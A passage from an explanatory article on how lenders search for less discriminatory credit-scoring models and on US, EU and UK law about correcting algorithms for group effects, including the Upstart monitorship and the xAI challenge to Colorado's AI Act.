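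Their relational framework judges each model against the other available models instead of a fixed mathematical definition of fairness. The lender chooses measures of its aims, such as wider access to credit and less harm to minority borrowers, plots the candidate models on those measures, and decides which trade-off to accept. This is a cheap way for a small institution to begin, but it produces few candidates because it compares only a handful of model families. The researchers demonstrate the approach on public records of mortgage applications from 2021. These records show lenders' decisions but not repayments, so a model can look accurate by reproducing past refusals.

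Engineers can instead make the gap part of what the model learns to minimise. In a simple version, training looks for the lowest value of

error rate + w × approval gap

where w is the number of points of error the lender would accept to narrow the gap by one point. The current model scores 14 + 20w and the alternative scores 14.5 + 14w, so the alternative wins whenever w is above about 0.08. In a related technique, adversarial debiasing, a second model looks for disparities in the first one's results and feeds them back during training. One engineer told Black and colleagues that a method of this kind had far more effect than dropping inputs.

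A penalty for disparities doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Some of the most accurate models in *Algorithmic UDAP* came from training methods designed to reduce disparities, apparently because these methods made the search more thorough. But most training methods can't work directly with counts of approvals and refusals, so they use smoother approximations. A lender that fails to find a better model this way can't be sure that none exists.

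Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, avoid the approximations by solving an explicit optimisation problem:

minimise the gap between groups, subject to FNR ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of would-be repayers the model refuses, and FPR is the false positive rate. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the current model's rates, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the largest increases the lender will tolerate, which can be zero. The method searches linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off. A solver eliminates whole sets of possible weights at a time. It returns the best model it finds and a lower limit on the gap that any linear model could achieve. If that model's gap equals the limit, no linear model can do better on that data. The method can therefore support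 a plaintiff's claim that a better model exists or a lender's claim that none does.

The researchers ran 18 audits on three public datasets, comparing linear alternatives with models trained in the ordinary way. The solver found a linear model with a smaller gap in every audit, though on German credit data it could improve on a random forest, a more complex kind of model, only by changing the balance between the two types of error. In 14 audits, it proved that its linear model was the best possible. In one audit, the gap in wrongful refusals between people with short credit histories and everyone else fell from 13.9 points to 3.3, and both error rates improved slightly. The solver fitted its models to the audit data, which overstates their performance, but the improvement held on separate test data in 15 of the 18 audits.

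All four methods need some data on group membership, at different stages.

| Method | When the lender uses group data |
|---|---|
| Dropping one input | After each retraining, to measure the gap |
| Training many candidates | After training, to choose among finished models |
| Adding a penalty | Throughout training |
| Explicit optimisation | Throughout the calculation that sets the model's weights |

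None of the finished models requires an applicant's group as an input when making a decision. It is disputed whether an intent-based standard allows developers to use group data earlier, while building the model.

If the lender can only estimate group membership, the search will reduce the estimated gap between groups. If those estimates rely on addresses, the search may therefore select a model that treats neighbourhoods more alike, even if it does little to reduce the gap between groups within a neighbourhood.

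### What counts as equal performance

Whether the alternative that approves 780 and 640 is good enough depends on the test.

| Test | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of accuracy | Falls by 0.5 points | No |
| Accuracy within one point | Falls by 0.5 points | Yes |
| As many good borrowers approved | Rises from 1,260 to 1,265 | Yes |
| Default rate within the current model's margin of error | 10.9%, against a range of 8.4% to 11.6% | Yes |
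| Neither overall error rate rises | FPR rises from 23.3% to 25.8% | No |
| No loss of profit | Falls by 4.8% | No |

The profit figure is based on a rule of thumb, cited by Gillis and colleagues, that one default costs as much as three repaid loans earn. On this basis, the current model earns the equivalent of 840 repaid loans (1,260 minus three times 140) and the alternative earns 800. The drop in profit comes entirely from the 40 additional loans in group B, half of which default. Profit from group A stays the same, because refusing five more defaulters saves as much as refusing 15 more repayers costs.

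Profit seems the most natural test because it counts each kind of mistake at its actual cost. It also makes the choice clearer, because a court would have to decide whether 4.8 percent of profit is too much to give up for 40 more approvals in B. Measured by accuracy, the same change is half a point, which sounds trivial by comparison.

Case law offers little help, because few lending cases get as far as discussing alternatives. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) looks at what regulators have said and done. The agency that supervises the government-sponsored mortgage companies has suggested that an alternative need only be comparably effective and may involve a minimal cost. When the CFPB investigated dealer markups at the car-loan companies of Honda and Toyota, it identified three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the lenders' interest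 income. These examples suggest that some loss is acceptable but don't establish how much, and the CFPB has since abandoned the legal theory behind its cases.

The choice of disparity measure can matter as much as the choice of performance measure. The alternative improves the ratio of approval rates but makes the true positive rates unequal. The current model approves 90 percent of good borrowers in both groups, while the alternative approves 88 percent in group A and 93 percent in group B. Gillis and colleagues measured disparity in their audits by the gap in wrongful refusals, and by that measure the alternative is more discriminatory. A court would probably count the alternative as an improvement, because most effects claims start from approval rates. The lender should still choose its measures and tolerances before it searches, because otherwise it could reject any alternative by picking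 a measure afterwards.

### The limits of a search

A model that narrows the gap in approval rates between groups on existing data may not narrow it for new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show how misleading a comparison on existing data can be. Suppose a court tests accuracy on the lender's old records and the approval gap on applications received since the model's launch. A plaintiff could offer a rule that approves only the people in the old records who repaid and everyone who has applied since the launch. The rule would have perfect accuracy and no gap on these tests, but it would be useless for deciding about anyone else. Very flexible models can cause a similar problem, less obviously, by memorising their training records.

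Laufer and colleagues therefore propose counting an alternative only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. Engineers normally check this on data they kept out of training. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's experts may already have seen all the data, so a court would have to rely partly on judgement, for instance by being more sceptical of a complex alternative to a simple model. The court could perhaps reduce this problem by withholding some recent applications from both sides.

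Hindsight is another difficulty. Suppose two models looked equally good before launch and the lender picked one arbitrarily. A year of applications then shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. It seems unfair to judge the lender's past conduct by those applications, because the lender couldn't have known. But they are good evidence about which model the lender should use from now on. Laufer and colleagues would judge past conduct by the data available before launch, but they leave open how a court should reconcile this with improving future decisions.

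They also tested a simple search on two public datasets. They retrained models repeatedly, chose the one with the smallest gap out of 100 candidates, and measured it on new data. On a dataset of US incomes, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's. For random forests retrained on different samples, the gap was about 1 point smaller and performance improved slightly. On the German credit data, which covers only 1,000 people, they found no reliable improvement.

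Even on the income data, the chosen random forest had the smallest gap of its 100 candidates only 37 percent of the time. So a lender that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Some scholars have suggested treating such a rejection as evidence against the firm. Laufer and colleagues argue against this, and they seem right, since it would punish lenders for searching and keeping records. A rejection could fairly count against a lender if the rejected model had clearly been better on the evidence the lender had at the time.

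The alternative's defaults are uncertain too. It approves at least 40 members of B whom the current model refuses, so the figure of 20 defaults is an estimate. The lender could base this estimate on similar people it has approved. Lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse would give a more reliable estimate but cost more.

A lender might also argue that finding the best alternative is computationally impossible. Laufer and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the number of kinds of applicant grows. Their proof relates it to the puzzle of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Approving each kind of applicant changes the gap and the lender's returns, and finding the best combination can require trying a vast number of combinations.

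But they also proved that a lender with full information about its applicants can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. If the law only penalises lenders for missing a significant improvement, the difficulty of finding the best model is a weak defence. The proof doesn't show that a lender with limited data will find a good approximation, though.

The last limit is that when base rates differ, a sufficiently accurate model can't have equal approval rates without losing some accuracy. Real models are rarely accurate enough for this to matter. In the running example, a lender with perfect foresight could equalize approval rates by approving 600 good borrowers from each group and refusing the other 200 good borrowers from A. It would make 1,200 good loans and no bad ones, which is worth far more than the current model's 1,260 good loans and 140 bad ones. So the difference in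 base rates doesn't prove that the current gap is necessary, even if no real model could close it completely.

### How lenders search in practice

The interviews by Black and colleagues show that disputes about performance are common inside lenders. The fair-lending team usually only advises, and business managers decide whether to adopt an alternative. Several people said modelling teams rejected almost any loss of performance. One described modellers who refused to consider an alternative because it scored 0.49, compared with 0.50 for the original, on a measure of how well a model separates borrowers who repay from those who default. A former regulator said several companies tolerated no loss of performance at all.

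Some participants thought it inconsistent for lenders to reject a fairer model over a small loss in performance when they accept larger losses in models they already use. Models become less accurate as conditions change, and lenders may let performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before rebuilding one. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive. A lender may accept gradual decline because rebuilding a model is expensive, whereas it can choose between two new models at no extra cost. The lender's threshold for rebuilding still gives a regulator a number to start from.

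Many lenders also separate the people who build models from those who test them for discrimination. The builders have no access to data on race or sex and often can't see the test results. One engineer described a frustrating process in which the testers told the builders to change a model but not what was wrong with it. This separation keeps protected characteristics out of the model, and it worked when models were small and easy to rebuild. But it makes it almost impossible for builders to apply a fairness penalty during training, because only the testers have the necessary data.

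Some firms have begun to relax the separation. One lets its model builders use an automatic tool that reports a model's estimated bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it. The firm's lawyer worried that someone could effectively recover the demographic information by running 150 versions through the tool. A cap also has a statistical purpose, because a model adjusted repeatedly to improve one test result may do well only on that test. But a very low cap would prevent the kind of search that Hays and colleagues found useful, which took around 60 models. A firm could avoid some of this conflict by training all its candidate models before testing any of them. Several participants said they were comfortable using demographic data only to choose among finished models.

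The search takes more work when there are many groups to consider. One engineer described a two-by-seven grid of groups, and a change that helps one group can easily hurt another. Other firms do much less. One lawyer's institution often skipped statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. An engineer said many institutions mainly wanted a search that would look credible to a regulator.

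The 35 participants included no one from a small institution or a state regulator, and some may have described their employers' practices generously. The interviews took place before the 2026 rule, so some of the firms may have stopped searching since then.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search at a real lender comes from Upstart, whose platform uses machine learning to assess and price personal loans. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's use of education data might disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges and colleges with many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model as an independent monitor. BLDS, the consultancy now suing the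 CFPB, helped with the analysis.

In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, reported no quantitative evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race, national origin or sex, though its method could not detect proxies formed by combining inputs inside the model. The price disparities it found were too small to pursue under its rules. But approval rates for Black applicants were low enough to trigger a search for less discriminatory alternatives, which the monitor required whenever the adverse impact ratio was statistically significant and below 0.90.

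The monitor searched by varying the model's settings and its combination of inputs. An alternative had to pass ordinary checks on model quality. It also could not create a significant new disparity for another protected group, significantly worsen an existing one, or be meaningfully less accurate for another group. The monitor found a model that it thought would probably have been a viable alternative. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same methods to future versions.

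Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger. It also developed its own search method based on adversarial debiasing but, citing operating costs, planned to use it mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would normally use a more traditional method. The monitor did not validate the new method, but recommended that Upstart use it whenever the ratio fell below 0.90, if it worked.

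The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how well an alternative model had to perform. The monitor estimated a range of likely performance for the current model and proposed accepting any alternative that performed within it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference. It argued that the monitor's approach would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate, and that the company depended on lenders and investors who were very sensitive to accuracy.

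The running example shows why the two methods can give different results. Suppose the lender tests both models on 10,000 applicants and gets the same percentages as before. The current model's accuracy is 86 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The alternative's 85.5 percent is inside that range, so it passes the monitor's test. But suppose the models make different predictions for only 300 applicants, and the alternative is right about 125 of them and the current model about the other 175. The difference of 50 is almost three standard errors, so by Upstart's method the alternative is clearly less accurate.

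Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is more accurate than another, because both are tested on the same applicants and most of the uncertainty cancels out. But the monitor was asking whether the difference was large enough to matter, and even a very small difference can be statistically certain. The monitor's own range answers that question imperfectly. If the range reflects only the size of the test sample, it shrinks as the sample grows, and the same alternative would fail with 100,000 applicants. A fixed tolerance, stated in money or defaults, would address the question more directly.

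Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might require an alternative to match the current model exactly. It warned that lenders would then rarely, if ever, adopt one, because they have usually optimised the current model for the same measure they use to compare the two. The parties and the monitor asked regulators to clarify when lenders should adopt an alternative.

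## Whether correcting for group effects is itself intentional discrimination

In the running example, a lender would adopt the alternative model because it approves 640 members of group B instead of 600. But that model also rejects at least 20 members of group A whom the current model approves. One of those applicants could sue, arguing that the lender changed its decision rule because of race. If a court agreed, federal law would forbid a step that New Jersey's rules may require.

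US courts test for intent in two ways. The first is to ask whether the decision would change if only the person's protected characteristic were different. The Supreme Court used this test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), when it held that an employer discriminates because of sex if it fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who was. The second, from *Feeney*, is to ask whether someone chose a rule because of its effect on a group. The two tests usually lead to the same result, but a blind model always passes the first and can still fail the second, which depends on the lender's reasons for choosing the model.

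The possible corrections run from the most direct use of group membership to the least.

| Correction | Would changing an applicant's group change the decision? | Did the lender act on group effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for each group | Yes | Yes |
| Group membership as an input | Yes, for some applicants | Not necessarily |
| Group membership used only in training | No | Yes |
| Choosing among blind models by their group effects | No | Yes |
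| Choosing neutral criteria for other reasons, knowing their effects | No | No |

US lawyers mostly agree that setting separate cut-offs for different groups is unlawful and that merely knowing about a system's effects on those groups is lawful. They disagree about much of the conduct between these two cases.

### Separate cut-offs and group membership as an input

Suppose the lender keeps its current risk grades but starts approving the 50 members of B in the 50 percent grade, while still refusing the 150 members of A in that grade. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.81, but each of the 150 could show that people with the same predicted risk got loans because they belonged to B.

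Hardly anyone thinks a commercial US lender may adjust scores or cut-offs by group. Regulation B forbids it, and so does section 1981, a statute from 1866 that gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on section 1981 to halt a grant contest that Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm in Atlanta, had opened only to businesses owned by Black women. Employment law has had an explicit ban since 1991, when Congress prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. During the 1980s the federal employment service had reported some aptitude scores as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group. Lenders had one exception, special purpose credit programmes, but the 2026 rule stops for-profit lenders from defining these by race, colour, national origin or sex.

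Using group membership as an input is a different kind of correction, because it usually aims at accuracy and can widen the approval gap. In the audit of the online loan platform, it would have lowered approval rates for Black applicants. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, defends some of these uses, arguing that the law has never prohibited every use of race and that a model might use it to interpret other information. Suppose frequent changes of address predict default in group A but not in group B, many of whose members move for seasonal work. A model without group membership as an input penalises all frequent movers equally. With that input, it could ignore the moves of B's members and still apply one risk cut-off to everybody, which Hellman would distinguish from holding B to a lower standard.

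The distinction seems ethically right, since the seasonal worker's complaint is that the blind model scores her file inaccurately. But it doesn't help a US lender much, because *Manhart* rejected accurate group statistics as a defence, and Regulation B's ban on using race or sex in a scoring system has no exception for accuracy.

### Using group membership only in training

When engineers penalize the approval gap during training, the finished model doesn't use an applicant's group as an input. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) treated such penalties as affirmative action, because they use race to change who gets the benefit, but concluded that the law left room for them. For private employers, Bent relied on *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a job-training program for Black workers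 until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. Courts developed that doctrine for employment, so a lender can't assume it extends to ECOA.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim objected to calling such corrections affirmative action. Affirmative action departs from some proper way of allocating a benefit, she argued, and building a model involves so many discretionary choices that there is often no proper version to depart from. A member of group A who is denied a loan under the alternative model has lost it only by comparison with one of many models the lender could have built. In her view, a developer who uses race to find and remove a model's bias is therefore not treating anyone worse because of race.

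Kim's argument is strongest when the models predict equally well. It weakens as the lender gives up more accuracy to narrow the gap between groups, because the more accurate model then looks like the one the lender would have used if nobody had checked for group effects.

*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), by Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley, identifies a different problem. A model that must narrow a gap without data on anyone's group can do so by favouring traits that are more common in the disadvantaged group, even irrelevant ones. In the paper's hiring simulation, employers had chosen people by work experience, and women had less of it on average. The corrected model also favoured long hair, which helped long-haired men and harmed short-haired women. This changed the order of candidates within each sex, although hair length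 was irrelevant to the job.

The earlier example, in which income explains the whole difference in default rates, shows the same thing in lending. A lender that approves only high-income applicants accepts 750 of 1,000 from group A and 250 of 1,000 from group B, a gap of 50 percentage points. Suppose 80 percent of B and 20 percent of A use the same mobile network at every income level, and the lender's training penalty leads the model to also approve that network's low-income customers.

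| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income, approved | 750 | 250 |
| Low income, on the network, newly approved | 50 | 600 |
| Low income, on another network, still refused | 200 | 150 |
| Total approved | 800 | 850 |

The gap has almost disappeared, but 50 members of A have loans because of their phone contracts, while 150 members of B with the same incomes and risk do not. The correction also takes more extra loans than separate cut-offs would. To equalise the two approval rates exactly by adding loans, a lender with separate cut-offs would need 500 more low-income borrowers, all from B. A lender that can only use the network would need about 591, because some of the extra loans go to A. Lipton and colleagues concluded that separate cut-offs are both more efficient and more transparent.

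US law leads to the opposite conclusion, since the model that uses the network passes the individual test and separate cut-offs fail it. Even so, the network is awkward for a lender to defend because it strongly influences who gets a loan but doesn't predict default, which suggests that someone included it for its group effects. A lender can reduce this risk by reviewing inputs before applying any penalty, so that training can only change the weights of inputs that have their own connection to repayment.

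### Choosing among finished models after *Ricci*

The leading case on correcting for group effects is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held written and oral exams for promotion in its fire department. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The city could promote only from the top scorers, and the ten who qualified for the eight vacancies were all white. Fearing a lawsuit over the exams' unequal effects, the city threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

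The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the city had intentionally discriminated. The city could have lawfully discarded the results only if it had "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost an effects claim. The low pass rate for Black candidates, about 54 percent of the white rate, was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not related to the job, or that it had turned down an equally valid alternative with less effect on minority candidates.

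Some computer scientists and lawyers read *Ricci* as a warning against correcting a model once it is in use. Joshua Kroll and colleagues took roughly that view in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) and advised developers to build fairness in during design. Kim replied the same year that *Ricci* is about withdrawing a benefit from identifiable people. The firefighters had studied for months for an exam whose rules the city had announced. Next month's loan applicants have no similar claim to be judged by the current model. The *Ricci* majority also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

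Kim's reading fits the facts and that passage. It supports the precaution of applying a replacement model only to new applications and never rescoring people the lender has already told they will get a loan. But the Court's reasoning started from the city's motive, which concerned the racial makeup of the successful candidates, and a lender can have the same motive when it designs a model. Most fair-lending lawyers probably share Kim's reading, but no appeals court seems to have applied it to a credit model.

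A lender that has properly searched for alternatives may be able to meet the *Ricci* standard anyway. If its log contains a model that performs as well as the current one and has a much smaller gap, that is strong evidence that the lender would lose an effects claim if it refused to switch. But *Ricci* reconciled two parts of one federal statute. If ECOA no longer covers effects, a New Jersey lender risks effects liability only under state law, and a state law can't excuse a violation of a federal one. The lender's best argument would then be that choosing between two blind models is not intentional discrimination.

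Justice Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that it had only postponed a harder question. He argued that an effects-based statute leads employers to examine the racial results of their policies and make decisions because of those results. He doubted that the government could require private employers to make such decisions if the Constitution forbids the government to make them itself. He acknowledged that an effects test might survive as a way of exposing hidden intent. His argument would also apply to state laws like New Jersey's. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on similar reasoning when it rejected the EEOC's guidelines in June 2026.

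### Neutral criteria after *Students for Fair Admissions*

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice Roberts objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that giving places to some applicants because of race denied them to others, and that the programmes had no clear end. The ruling directly concerns public bodies and institutions that take federal money. It affects a private lender mainly by making courts more hostile to benevolent uses of race, and by strengthening constitutional challenges to state laws that might encourage them.

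The universities had openly considered each applicant's race, which a blind credit model does not do. But Roberts also wrote that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Opponents of race-conscious policies read this as covering neutral criteria that an institution chooses for their racial effects. Appeals courts have considered that argument in disputes over selective public schools.

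Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia dropped its entrance exam in 2020, reserved places for the best students at every middle school in its area, and gave credit for factors such as low family income. Application readers didn't know any applicant's race. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 percent. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the Fourth Circuit upheld the plan, a month before the Harvard ruling. Asian American students were about 49 percent of applicants, so they still received offers at an above-average rate, and the court found no evidence that the board had wanted to harm them.

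In December 2023 the First Circuit upheld a temporary plan for Boston's three exam schools, which awarded most places by grades within each postcode. Under the plan, the white share of places fell from 40 to 31 percent and the Asian share from 21 to 18 percent, though both groups remained overrepresented relative to the city's school-age children. The Supreme Court declined to hear both this case and the Virginia case, and Justice Alito dissented each time. In the Virginia case, he argued that the lower court had in effect allowed intentional discrimination against a successful group so long as the group remained successful.

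In 2025, however, the Third Circuit revived a challenge to Philadelphia's admissions lottery, which gave preference to qualified students from certain zip codes. It held that a jury could find that officials had acted for a racial purpose. Federal courts in Massachusetts follow the First Circuit, and those in New Jersey follow the Third. The hypothetical lender therefore faces less legal risk in Massachusetts than in New Jersey, even though New Jersey's law gives it the strongest reason to act.

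A lender should find it easier than a school to show that it didn't intend to harm a group, because it has no fixed number of loans. A school with 500 places can admit more of one group only by admitting fewer of another, which makes it hard to separate a wish to help from a willingness to harm. If a lender replaces an input and approves 40 more members of B, it would willingly approve more members of A as well, so under *Feeney* it didn't choose the model because of any harm to A. Regulation B leaves less room for this argument, because it also covers proxies that a creditor designs to favor a group. The lender would have to argue that a whole model, made of inputs that each help to predict default, is not a proxy for anything.

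The Justice Department stated the stricter view in July 2025 guidance for organisations that receive federal funds. It warned that neutral criteria are unlawful proxies if an organisation designs or applies them to advantage or disadvantage people by race or sex. The new Regulation B uses almost the same words. One example in the guidance is a scholarship for underserved areas, if the funder chose those areas to increase the share of particular racial groups. The plans in Virginia and Boston would be hard to defend under this view. The guidance doesn't bind courts, and most lenders receive no federal funds, but it shows how the department would probably argue a case.

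Even the guidance does not object to a lender choosing neutral criteria for business reasons while knowing their effects. *Feeney* protects that choice, and Scalia went further in a 1989 case on city contracts. He wrote that a state may favour small or new businesses to open a market to people whom discrimination had kept out. He added that such a preference might have unequal racial effects but would not be based on race. His view is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's position, and it suggests that a judge can oppose racial preferences without treating every concern about racial results as a racial preference.

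### Whether effects liability pushes lenders to use race

The CFPB used a version of Scalia's argument to support its 2026 rule, warning that lenders who have to monitor their results by race may start to adjust their decisions by race. A lender can most easily avoid being sued over a ratio by controlling it. Justice Kennedy had expressed the same concern in *Inclusive Communities*, warning that liability based on statistics alone could lead to numerical quotas and raise serious constitutional questions.

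Supporters of effects-based liability point out that Kennedy kept the doctrine despite this worry, addressing it by narrowing the claim and telling courts to remove an unlawful policy by race-neutral means. They add that the law already bans quotas, so a lender worried about its ratio can lawfully change its criteria but not how it treats individuals. Kennedy also thought that looking at effects helps uncover prejudice that people hide or don't recognise in themselves.

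The interviews by Black and colleagues support the reply more than the prediction. Firms managing their approvals to a quota would be unlikely to have let modelling teams reject fairer models over tiny losses of performance. But people who ran quotas would also be unlikely to admit it to researchers. The Bureau is right that effects liability makes lenders look at race. Its argument depends on whether looking at race and then choosing a different rule for everyone counts as treating someone differently.

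### Colorado's law and the xAI lawsuit

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state with a comprehensive statute on artificial intelligence. The law required developers of "high-risk" systems, and the businesses using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in important decisions, including those on loans, jobs, housing and insurance. Businesses also had to adopt risk-management policies and carry out impact assessments. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) exempted systems used solely for self-testing, or solely for widening a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

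Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act with reservations, noting that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". The legislature later postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. It said that Grok could count as high-risk because, for example, mortgage brokers can use it in underwriting. Besides making claims about free speech, interstate commerce and vague wording, xAI argued that developers trying to prevent unequal effects might "overcorrect" and so cause the discrimination the law was meant to stop, and that there was no clear point at which they had done enough. It described the diversity exemption as a safe harbour, because a developer that built a system favouring certain groups would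 escape the duty altogether, while one that built a neutral system would risk liability for its effects.

The United States joined the case on 24 April, the first time the National Law Review had seen the Justice Department join a challenge to a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) said the Colorado law violated the Equal Protection Clause, the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment by states. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argues that the law "compels discrimination" by imposing liability for disparate impact and "authorizes discrimination" through the diversity exemption. In a passage of its filing quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the department says businesses would adjust their systems to remove disparities until "demographic calibration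 becomes the standard for compliance".

The compulsion claim applies Scalia's argument to software, but Colorado's wording made it harder to prove. The duty covered only "unlawful" impacts, so a disparity allowed under existing law should not have triggered it, although xAI fairly objected that the statute didn't explain which impacts were unlawful. The definition also included differential treatment, so a lender that set separate cut-offs for different groups to comply with the law would have breached the duty it was trying to meet, unless the exemption applied.

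The claim about the exemption seems stronger. Widening a pool of job applicants sounds like recruitment, which need not affect who gets the job. But a lender widens its pool of customers by approving more people, so the exemption could have covered separate cut-offs chosen solely to widen that pool.

No court has ruled on either claim. The parties agreed to a pause, and on 27 April a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to enforce the law, or investigate under it, for anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described the protection as applying to alleged violations generally, not just to xAI's.

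Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive". LexBlog attributes the substance of the new law less to the lawsuit than to pressure from business and a working group set up by the governor. It credits the federal government and xAI mainly with speeding up the end of the process.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement drops the duty of care, risk-management policies and impact assessments, and instead requires businesses to tell people about automated decisions and explain unfavourable ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps developers and users of these systems liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and complying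 with the disclosure rules is no defence. Courts are to divide fault between developer and user, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A lender that buys its model from a vendor can therefore still be liable for its share of the fault.

The lawsuit is still open. The court's order also covers the replacement law, and xAI's request is due 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The Colorado Attorney General's office filed draft rules on 11 August, scheduled a hearing for 26 October and has to finish before the new year, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If it adopts the final rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January. The docket showed no such request by mid-November.

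The National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot because the duty at the centre of the case no longer exists. The new law's duty to explain a refusal gives nobody a reason to adjust approval rates by race, so the Justice Department would have trouble arguing that the law compels discrimination. The mortgage bankers' challenge to New Jersey's rule now looks more likely to lead to a ruling on the constitutional question.

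### Positive action in Europe and the UK

European lawyers discuss the same corrections as positive action, meaning measures that help a disadvantaged group. EU law permits positive action within limits. The directive on racial equality allows member states to keep or adopt specific measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. The directive gives this permission to states, so a private lender needs support in national law.

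The Court of Justice set the main limits in cases about public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference that did not apply if reasons specific to the man tipped the balance in his favour. A lender's separate cut-offs would resemble the rule in *Kalanke* but go further, because they would prefer people with a higher predicted risk over people with a lower one.

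The EU has also restricted the use of sex as an input. Its law once let insurers charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. The Court of Justice struck down that exemption in *Test-Achats* (2011), so an insurer can no longer use sex to set an individual's premium, even if sex predicts claims accurately.

In the UK, section 158 of the Equality Act 2010 lets anyone, including private firms, take proportionate steps to overcome a disadvantage that they reasonably think is connected to a protected characteristic. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court upheld a housing charity's policy of giving its homes only to Orthodox Jewish families, who faced poverty, overcrowding and open hostility in the ordinary market. A for-profit lender could probably rely on section 158 to advertise in a particular community or design a product for it. Separate cut-offs would be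 harder to defend as proportionate, particularly where the extra borrowers had a 50 percent risk of default, because many of them would end up worse off.

Section 159, which covers recruitment and promotion, allows an employer to prefer a member of a disadvantaged group only to break a tie between equally qualified people. Cheshire Police tried to meet this condition by treating all 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally qualified, then gave priority to those from underrepresented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, because the candidates were not equal. A lender that treated everyone above its cut-off as equally creditworthy would make the same mistake.

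Choosing among blind models is less controversial in Europe than in the United States. A blind model gives an applicant the same answer whatever their ethnicity, which is usually enough to avoid direct discrimination unless an input matches the protected characteristic exactly or the lender meant to exclude a group. Indirect discrimination also depends on whether a less harmful rule would have served the lender's aim, so the lender has to compare how models affect different groups. European law has no equivalent of *Ricci*, though the courts have yet to consider a model chosen from hundreds of candidates for its effect on one group.

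### Two accounts of what makes discrimination wrong

Much of this disagreement comes from different views about why discrimination is wrong. One view, which US scholars call anticlassification, holds that everyone is entitled to be judged on their own record, so sorting people by race or sex is wrong whatever the motive and whichever group gains. Roberts's opinion in the Harvard case is close to this view.

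The other account, antisubordination, holds that the wrong is keeping a group in a lower social position. A rule that never mentions race can do this as effectively as one that does, and a classification that helps the group out of that position may not be wrong. Owen Fiss set out an early version of this view in his 1976 article *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause*. Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel argued in 2003 that American law has drawn on both accounts since the 1950s, and that courts could avoid choosing between them because the openly racist laws of that period were wrong under either.

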